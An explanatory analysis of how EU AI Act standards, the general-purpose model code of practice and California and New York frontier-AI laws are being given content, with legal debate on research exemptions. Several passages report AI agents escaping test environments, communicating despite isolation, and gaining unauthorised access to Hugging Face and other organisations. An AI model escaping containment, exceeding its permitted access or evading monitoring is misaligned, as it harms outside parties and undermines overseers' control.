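Under the Act, the person overseeing an AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much. The Act does not specify how a provider can prove any of this.

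Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, with a button that lets the recruiter change the ranking. A committee could require a test in which the company hides 100 plainly wrong rankings among 1,000 applications and counts how many a recruiter corrects. The committee would then have to decide the pass mark, who takes the test, and how long they get. A recruiter with five minutes per application might catch 80 of the errors, and one with 30 seconds might catch 30. The same software would pass in one office and fail in another, and the company that sells it doesn't control how either office works.

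The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards makes them harder to write. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that tests should be reproducible and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard for a hiring tool can therefore regulate its screen and button, but hardly the workload of the recruiter who oversees it, which may matter more. The Act separately requires employers to assign competent people. Under the checklist, committees should also avoid interpreting the law, but they can't set a pass mark for human oversight without interpreting the Act's requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively".

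### Two missed deadlines

The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Parliament and the member states had agreed on the text of the Act. The Commission lists ten areas on its website, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021, writes the standards.

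The standards were first due in April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, they found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. A committee would normally hope to settle these issues early on, but they were still unresolved two months before the deadline.

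The committee missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final Act and allowed two more months, until August. The committee missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

### The attempt to speed things up

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Second, if the national standards bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the usual formal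 vote. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

National bodies can therefore still have their say at the enquiry, but they can no longer check whether the committee has acted on their comments before the standard is published. If a consumer group points out a loophole, the first published version may still contain it. Companies that follow that version could then get a presumption of conformity, unless the Commission excludes the faulty passage, as it did when a standard for connected devices made passwords optional.

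The change also moved the drafting from open working groups to a few people. Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith attributes these to a conflict between meeting the August 2026 date and producing sound standards that most participants support. CEN and CENELEC called the measures temporary and said they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups.

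### One finished standard

The first standard to come out was EN 18286, on quality management. It went through the national bodies' formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and announced its publication at the end of the month.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The presumption of conformity dates from then, about three years and five months after the Commission's request. The same steps took just under two and a half years for connected devices.

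CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for tasks such as design, testing, record-keeping and incident reporting. Inspectors can check these procedures, but Article 17 also requires a provider's quality system to include its risk management, and the standard on risk management is not ready. A provider can now show that it has a proper procedure for reaching an acceptable level of risk, but nobody has said what that level is.

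ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standardisation, helped write EN 18286 and is more positive about it. It says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards by turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify. This is true of procedural safeguards.

According to the European Parliament's research service, the rest of the standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, three weeks into the quarter for which CEN and CENELEC had promised them.

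### Why the others take so long

For quality management, the committee had an obvious starting point in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations should manage their use and development of AI. The Commission rejected it as a basis for compliance with Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall purpose were too different from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. In the AI Act, it means the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people who have never dealt with the organisation. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and neglect the second, for instance if its software treated applicants unfairly but nobody found out. The committee therefore had to write a new standard, even though quality management was the area where it had the most existing work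 to use.

The standards committee has less existing work to draw on for accuracy, robustness and oversight. Engineers have few agreed tests for AI, and the Commission wants tests that anybody can repeat. If the committee writes general requirements instead, the Commission may send them back as too imprecise.

Fundamental rights add a difficulty that standards for radio equipment mostly did not have. The European Commission (2025) conceded to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that including them in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It said it had asked CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on rights, and that more rights experts took part than in other product safety work. But expertise doesn't settle how many qualified women a screening tool may wrongly reject. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards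 for artificial intelligence* describes such matters as "broader discretionary choices", which the standards organisations have to make alongside the technical ones. More testing can't resolve disagreements about these choices, so a committee that works by consensus is likely to get stuck or agree on vague wording.

The size of the committee makes agreement even harder because more people can object to a draft. Leon Smith reports that JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure that anyone in the standards world has seen. Its size and inclusiveness are partly a response to the old complaint that engineers from large companies write standards among themselves.

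Some of the delay came from the EU institutions. The committee worked for two years from a request that predated the Act, so its experts were filling gaps in a law whose wording was still changing. Asking early was still sensible, since waiting for the final text would have added another year. The Commission did not fully review the drafts until 21 months after the request.

The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for its own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which were to include practical examples. The guidelines matter because the Act exempts some systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring if they pose no "significant risk of harm". Software that sorts applications by language probably qualifies, since it performs a narrow procedural task, but software that ranks the applicants does not. A tool that summarises each CV for the recruiter is harder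 to classify, and its maker needs to know whether the high-risk duties apply before working out what they require. A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system.

These guidelines were late even though no committee of hundreds had to agree on them. This suggests that the need for consensus explains only part of the standards' delay, and that the questions themselves are hard to answer.

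### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes of their meetings and the names of consultants' clients. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work.

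The Commission disputed most of this in its reply of 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). It cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. A body representing small businesses leads the working group on quality and risk management standards, and the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness. The Commission also considered industry's central role reasonable, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

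Outsiders can't tell which side is right about the balance. The Commission holds no official figures. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why the complainant wanted their clients named. A headcount would also be a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an engineer to spend months on a draft that a charity's expert reads in an evening. The EU pays the four officially recognised groups for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year, but that has to cover their work on standards for every kind of product.

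When asked about the minutes, the Commission answered that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access does not cover drafts and meeting papers, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, which now include EN 18286. Before a standard is cited, the public can comment on a draft at the enquiry stage but cannot see the arguments that shaped it. The Commission's reading fits the Court's reasoning, which was based on the legal effects of a finished standard. It also means that the public has no right of access until after the important choices have been made.

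Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025). But she wanted the process to be more open, and two days later her office announced that she had asked the Commission to raise this with the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can only recommend changes, so the outcome depends on how hard the Commission presses CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies with their own rules.

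Her request came in the same quarter as the new target date. Publishing a list of names and employers could make the work more open without slowing it much. Giving more groups a real part in the drafting would take time, and the October 2025 measures moved away from wider participation.

### The postponement

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that companies would have to comply with the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were in place, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The proposal also set latest start dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, in case the support never came.

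The Parliament and the Council kept those dates but dropped the link between the start date and the standards. A moving start date would have made planning difficult, and it would have given companies with experts on the committee a reason to want the standards late. With fixed dates, a late standard hurts the companies that were counting on it.

Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the final text from the European Parliament and Council (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

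| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble lists late standards as one reason, along with late guidance and member states' failure to set up their authorities on time. Even if the standards had been ready, the Act could not have been enforced in a country that had no authority in place to enforce it.

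The regulation also directly fills a gap in the Act, which had defined "safety component" so loosely that providers could not tell whether their systems were high-risk. Under the new definition, a component performs a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency do not count, according to the preamble. AI that spots scratches in the paint at a car factory therefore clearly falls outside this part of the definition, though a component can still qualify if its failure would endanger people. The amendment took eight months from proposal to law, much less time than any of the standards.

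Elsewhere, the regulation creates new work. It moves AI in machinery into the separate law on machines, and the Commission must now write matching requirements under that law by August 2028. It also calls for further standards that combine the AI requirements with those for particular products, and these are supposed to build on AI standards that mostly don't exist yet.

### Legal certainty or a reward for delay?

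The argument for postponing is that companies carry an extra burden of proof without a standard, and the burden grows if authorities in different countries disagree about what "appropriate" accuracy is. Large companies can carry it, but a small firm that sells one screening tool might withdraw the tool, even if it is better than what recruiters do by hand. Leon Smith reports that, while the delay was still under discussion, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said standards and guidelines were needed before the law started to apply. The principle of legal certainty supports her view, at least where companies face large fines.

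Critics of the postponement want different things. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk requirements excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. A later start date won't help if the requirements can't be turned into workable standards.

The opposite criticism is that the public loses protection because private committees missed their deadlines. Job applicants in 2026 and most of 2027 go without the Act's safeguards on screening software, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. Many of the people writing the standards work for firms that gain from a delay, though nothing shows that companies stalled the work on purpose. The EU had already postponed the cybersecurity rules for connected devices because the standards for those were late too. Companies that prepared early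 for August 2026 spent money that their competitors saved, and will probably be slower to prepare next time.

Part of the loss is permanent because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless the provider significantly changes their design. (Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even if unchanged.) Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that launches a screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements. Most AI software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption, but "significant" is another vague term, and providers will have a reason to read it narrowly.

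The EU sometimes imposes requirements before standards exist. From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably be used for this must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those, but the preamble gives examples, such as filtering training data and blocking certain requests. Legislators evidently thought the harm was serious enough to act without a standard, and the idea of a safeguard clear enough for companies to comply.

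That approach could have worked for some of the high-risk duties. Companies can keep logs and write technical documentation without any new science. The duty to have a quality management system now has a cited standard, but the duty won't bind companies for more than a year. The EU would have done better to start these duties in 2026 or early 2027 and postpone only those that depend on unsettled measurements, such as accuracy and robustness. Starting in stages would have complicated the law, but it would have given regulators some experience before the harder duties began.

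The new dates leave little room for further delay. If CEN and CENELEC publish the remaining standards by the end of 2026, and the Commission needs three months for each as it did for EN 18286, companies will have about eight months to adapt before December 2027. The Commission may need longer for standards that deal with discrimination or human oversight than for one about procedures. Another eight-month delay would leave companies with almost no time to adapt before the deadline, as in the summer of 2026.

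## Who decides what the EU AI Act requires of the most powerful models?

The July 2026 postponement gave no extra time to the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. In place of a harmonised standard, they have a code of practice written by independent experts and guidelines from the Commission, and they supply much of the remaining detail themselves.

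### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* have the strictest duties. The law presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission decides.

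Article 55 requires such a provider to do four things. It must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes having testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that come from developing, selling or using the model. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with "adequate" cybersecurity.

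A company that wants to comply still needs to know which tests reflect the state of the art, how many days of delay are undue, and which attackers its security has to stop.

### How the code turned duties into steps

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice. Work began on 30 September 2024 with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and government. A small group of independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks late, but the work took just over nine months, while the standard on quality management took over three years. Participants could object to passages in the code but had no vote to block them.

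The code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, attacks on computer systems, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Each company writes a *safety and security framework* that explains how it will find and assess these risks and divides each risk into tiers, mainly by what a model can do.

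Suppose a company defines two tiers for computer attacks. A model in the lower tier helps a skilled attacker work faster, and one in the upper tier can break into a well-protected network by itself. The company might decide to sell a lower-tier model to anyone, as long as it monitors use, and an upper-tier model only to security firms it has vetted. It then tests each new model to determine its tier and decides whether to go ahead. The code also calls for lighter tests at points the company chooses in advance, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power.

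Independent evaluators should normally also test the model before release. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The company sends the results to the AI Office in a *model report*. As Pistillo notes, the report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop other models and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

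The code fills some gaps with numbers. It turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The legislature left the level of acceptable risk to the experts, but they prescribed only a procedure and left most of the decision to the companies. Each company sets the boundaries between risk tiers and decides what it will accept in each, and the AI Office can object afterwards.

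### What changed between the drafts

One of the main disputes was over the list of risks. The December 2024 draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March draft moved it to a list of risks to consider, and civil society groups protested. The final text requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but discrimination did not return to the mandatory list.

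That choice affects enforcement. When the AI Office's powers began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named threats to fundamental rights alongside the code's four risks. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned against spending all the enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control. An official who follows the code's structure will tend to do that, because every signatory must produce tests and tiers for those risks.

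The experts also loosened the wording on security. The March draft referred to a security level published by the research institute RAND and designed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In the final version, the company defines its own security goal, which has to cover insiders, non-government outside attackers, and any other attackers it expects. The new wording will stay current longer than a fixed level, but it gives an inspector less to check.

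Most leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet every obligation in Article 55, and has to find another way to show that it does.

### Why the code protects companies less than a standard

Under Article 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. The Commission and a board of member state representatives approved the code as adequate in August 2025, but this did not make it a harmonised standard.

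If something goes wrong, a developer that followed the code has good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume compliance and may still conclude that the developer's tests were too weak or its risk tiers too lenient. Much of what the developer has to defend is its own framework, which nobody approved in advance.

Signing the code has practical advantages. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. During the first year, it treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. A provider that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, so it will probably receive more questions.

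### Who counts as a provider

A company first needs to know whether it is a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do many different tasks competently. Nobody can measure these directly, so under the guidelines a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, because it is too narrow.

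The Commission raised this figure after consulting the public. Several models below it came from universities and non-profit researchers, and the Commission thought they didn't represent what the law should cover. In effect, it chose the number partly based on who would be covered, much as the FCC's thresholds for network sharing depended on the local markets they would cover.

Companies also adapt one another's models. The Act does not specify how much change makes the adapter a provider in its own right, so the guidelines set a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A firm that retrains that model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider, while a firm that adapts it for legal work with 5 × 10^23 does not. The new provider has to document only its own changes, but it also takes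 on the duties in Article 55 because the original model carries systemic risk.

Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train a model. If a firm can neither find out nor estimate that figure for the original model, and the model has systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that uses 5 × 10^24 operations can therefore exceed the threshold only because it doesn't know how much compute the original model took.

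The test is easy to apply, but it measures computing power rather than danger. A few hours of extra training can remove a model's safeguards while using far less than one third of the original computing power. The Commission defends computing power only as the most suitable measure at present. It can revise the guidelines without Parliament, but changing the 10^25 presumption takes a formal legal act.

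The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. If the original developer trains its own model further, the result is legally still the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins with its main training run, long before release.

### The AI Office gets its powers

Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask companies for help but not compel them. The EU sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models. It can now also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in extreme cases restrict a model's sale in the EU. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at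 the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

Few staff were available to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises them, and employees of AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel. The US government has attacked EU fines on American technology companies, which makes it politically harder to bring a first case against two of them.

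Such a case arose almost immediately. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, as Fortune (2026) and Constantin report.

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers began. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the first known information requests, from early September. The Commission did not name the recipients. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control, and on 14 October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026),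 which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies handed over voluntarily were insufficient. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

In early December the Commission was assessing the answers. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal investigations that month or in January. OpenAI also faced two lawsuits in California over the Hugging Face break-in. A legal nonprofit filed one, according to Bot Mutiny, and the state filed the other in November.

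### Do the research exclusions cover these tests?

Lawyers had anticipated this problem. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that in April 2025 companies were unsure, among other things, whether the Act applied during development and how far its research exemption extended. Two exclusions are relevant, and they protect different things.

The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) covers only models and systems "specifically developed" and put into service for that "sole purpose", so it is a poor defence for a company that intends to sell the model. Pistillo suggests borrowing a test from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place on a small scale and under controlled conditions. Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study the behaviour, would pass this test. Agents that escape their test environment and attack a company would be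 harder to exempt, because it is difficult to call those conditions controlled.

Pistillo concedes that the chemicals test is open to challenge. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the preamble to the GDPR counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. But even if "scientific" were read broadly, the word "sole" would still apply.

The companies have a better defence in Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models and systems before they go on the market or into service. The exclusion doesn't require the research to be scientific, and both incidents happened before the models went on sale in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

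The definition of a general-purpose model supports him. It leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If so, a model still being tested before release is not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, and Article 55 does not apply to it.

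The Commission could answer in several ways. It could argue that Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", and that an agent on the open internet is in the real world. This argument looks weak, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An escape from a simulated environment hardly fits that definition, since the company was running a laboratory test and failed to contain it.

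A Commission official gave Euronews another answer, comparing the incidents to a virus that escapes from a lab. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out and affects the EU market. This reading has little support in the Act's text, though it is appealing as policy because Hugging Face's EU customers suffer the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and putting a system into service means supplying it to be used for its intended purpose, but OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. An effect on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but the Act's scope depends on supply or use.

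### Whether the duty reaches back into development

The Commission's best argument starts from Article 55, which expressly covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model. The preamble calls for measures throughout the model's lifecycle and says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. Providers must also notify the Commission when they learn that training will cross the compute threshold, so at least one duty can begin before a model is finished. The Commission's FAQ goes further, saying that if a provider contests a model's classification and loses, its duties run "from the moment the model meets the compute threshold", which normally happens during training.

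The companies can reply that developers keep training models after release, so the word "development" has a use even if everything before release is exempt. In the preamble, the sentence after the one containing "always" also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. And the Act can require a provider to announce a model early without regulating every test between the announcement and release.

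The two articles are consistent if the duty begins at release but covers risks that arose during development. While a company is only testing a model, it owes nothing under Article 55. Once it sells the model, it must be able to show that it dealt with those risks as they arose. Pistillo similarly distinguishes internal use as such from the duties that providers of covered models have before public release. On this reading, a company that let agents escape in July and sold the same model in October could be fined for poor risk assessment in July, while a company that abandoned the model could not, even if its agents did more damage. This is an odd result for a safety law, but it gives effect to the wording of both articles.

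Bloomberg's sources described a theory of this kind when they said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory is more promising than the lab-escape theory because it relies on the Act's wording, but it is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce in the testing phase.

Facts that outsiders do not have could make the Commission's task much easier. If the agent ran on a further-trained version of a model already on sale in the EU, the guidelines would treat it as the same model, so the test would not count as taking place before release. That would not follow if the model came from a new main training run.

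The other fact is whether employees were already using the model for ordinary work. The scope clause covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market, but the preamble counts a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that companies normally use models in-house this way, because a model needs tools and permissions to be useful. The preamble exempts purely internal processes, but according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The use would still need a link to the EU, such as staff in a European office.

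OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a code that calls for risk assessment during development, before a model goes on the market. Signing it weakens any claim that they had no warning of the Commission's view. It doesn't prove that the Act applies at that stage, because a voluntary code cannot extend a statute. If the judges find the text unclear, the companies can still argue that they should not pay a large fine for reading it as many lawyers did.

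On the public facts, Article 2(8) protects a company whose model was only being tested and never reached the EU market. The Commission has a reasonable case if the company later sold the model, and a stronger one if the model was already on sale or in everyday use. The AI Office therefore needs dates, training records and lists of internal users more than a theory about escapes.

### Who could settle it

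The Commission can publish new guidelines at any time, but it acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The shortest route to a ruling from that court starts with a fine. To impose one, the Commission would open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings, hear the reply and adopt a decision. The company could then sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Either side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

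This route avoids two sources of delay under the GDPR. The Commission enforces these duties alone, so no lead authority has to circulate a draft decision to its counterparts, and the case needs no preliminary reference from a national judge. EU judges would decide for themselves what "put into service" means, but they usually leave the Commission some room in complex technical assessments. The Commission therefore has a better chance of deference on whether a company's tests were adequate than on whether the Act covered them.

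A company might get a ruling earlier by refusing to hand over information on the ground that the Act does not apply, then challenging the resulting fine. Few companies would want customers and investors to see them take that risk. A ruling could also come through a preliminary reference. If a European customer of Hugging Face sued OpenAI for damages and relied on the Act, the national judge could ask the Court of Justice whether the Act covered the test.

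Parliament and the Council could also rewrite Article 2(8). They changed the definition of a safety component in eight months, but that change mainly narrowed the law. An amendment that extended the law to testing would face much more opposition from developers.

The case may well end without settling what the Act requires. If a provider offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to isolate their test environments better and let outsiders inspect them, without admitting that the Act required it. The Commission would get safer tests within months and avoid the risk of losing in court. Other developers would still not know whether the AI Office could make them do the same.

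## How are US states and courts giving content to AI safety duties?

California's SB 53 clearly covers models that their developers have not released, whereas the Commission and the AI companies disagree about whether EU law does. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the company's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from its own use of its models.

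SB 53 does not require the framework to be effective, however. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, explains that developers only have to describe "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company can therefore comply by setting lax limits and keeping to them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally went further than California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, and the amended version dropped the ban. The two states now require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE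 Act*.

So neither statute contains a general duty to take reasonable care. People who want courts to impose one on AI developers have to rely on much older laws.

### What counts as catastrophic

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the California text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also have given expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

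The words around the figures are open to interpretation. Suppose someone trying to grow a dangerous virus finds most of the steps in textbooks, and a model explains why his first attempt failed. Whether the model "materially" contributed depends on how likely he was to succeed without it, which nobody can test. "Foreseeable and material" also leaves the required probability open. A 1 in 100 chance of a thousand deaths is surely material and a 1 in a billion chance surely isn't, but experts' estimates for a real model could fall almost anywhere in between. "Single incident" is unclear too. If copies of one model extort $2 million from each of 600 hospitals in a week, the loss is $1.2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 600.

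Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same wording for New York. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, as far as is known, so the break-in does not appear to meet this test.

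The incident might fit one other category, which requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, explains that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had turned off the usual safeguards to do so. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another but found an unintended way to communicate. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test invites such behaviour. California could reply that OpenAI designed the test to see its agents attack a target inside it, not to see whether they would deceive their supervisors. Both readings are plausible, so a law written for AI safety failures may not have required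 OpenAI to report one of the best-known failures of the year.

### Companies write the terms they have to follow

Much of the remaining vagueness is in the companies' own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "High", according to *OpenAI Faces California AI Safety Law Scrutiny* (2026). The company denied breaking the law. It called its framework's wording ambiguous, but said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods.

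A court would have to settle that dispute by interpreting OpenAI's document, much as it would a contract. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such principle. It forbids large developers to make false statements about their compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with an ambiguous framework can use that exception more easily than one with a clear framework, which weakens the incentive to draft clearly.

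### A frontier model without a frontier developer

The 10^26 threshold is a rule, but it is hard to apply when one company builds on another's model. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) asks what happens when a company *fine-tunes* an existing model, which means training it further for the company's own purposes.

Suppose company A trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and lets anyone download it. Company B then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. Neither figure reaches the threshold, but together they do:

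9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

SB 53 counts the computing power used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so B's version is a frontier model. Curl worries that this rule could turn a company like Airbnb into a frontier developer. Airbnb, whose revenue is far above $500 million, makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing power it used for Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could calculate the total.

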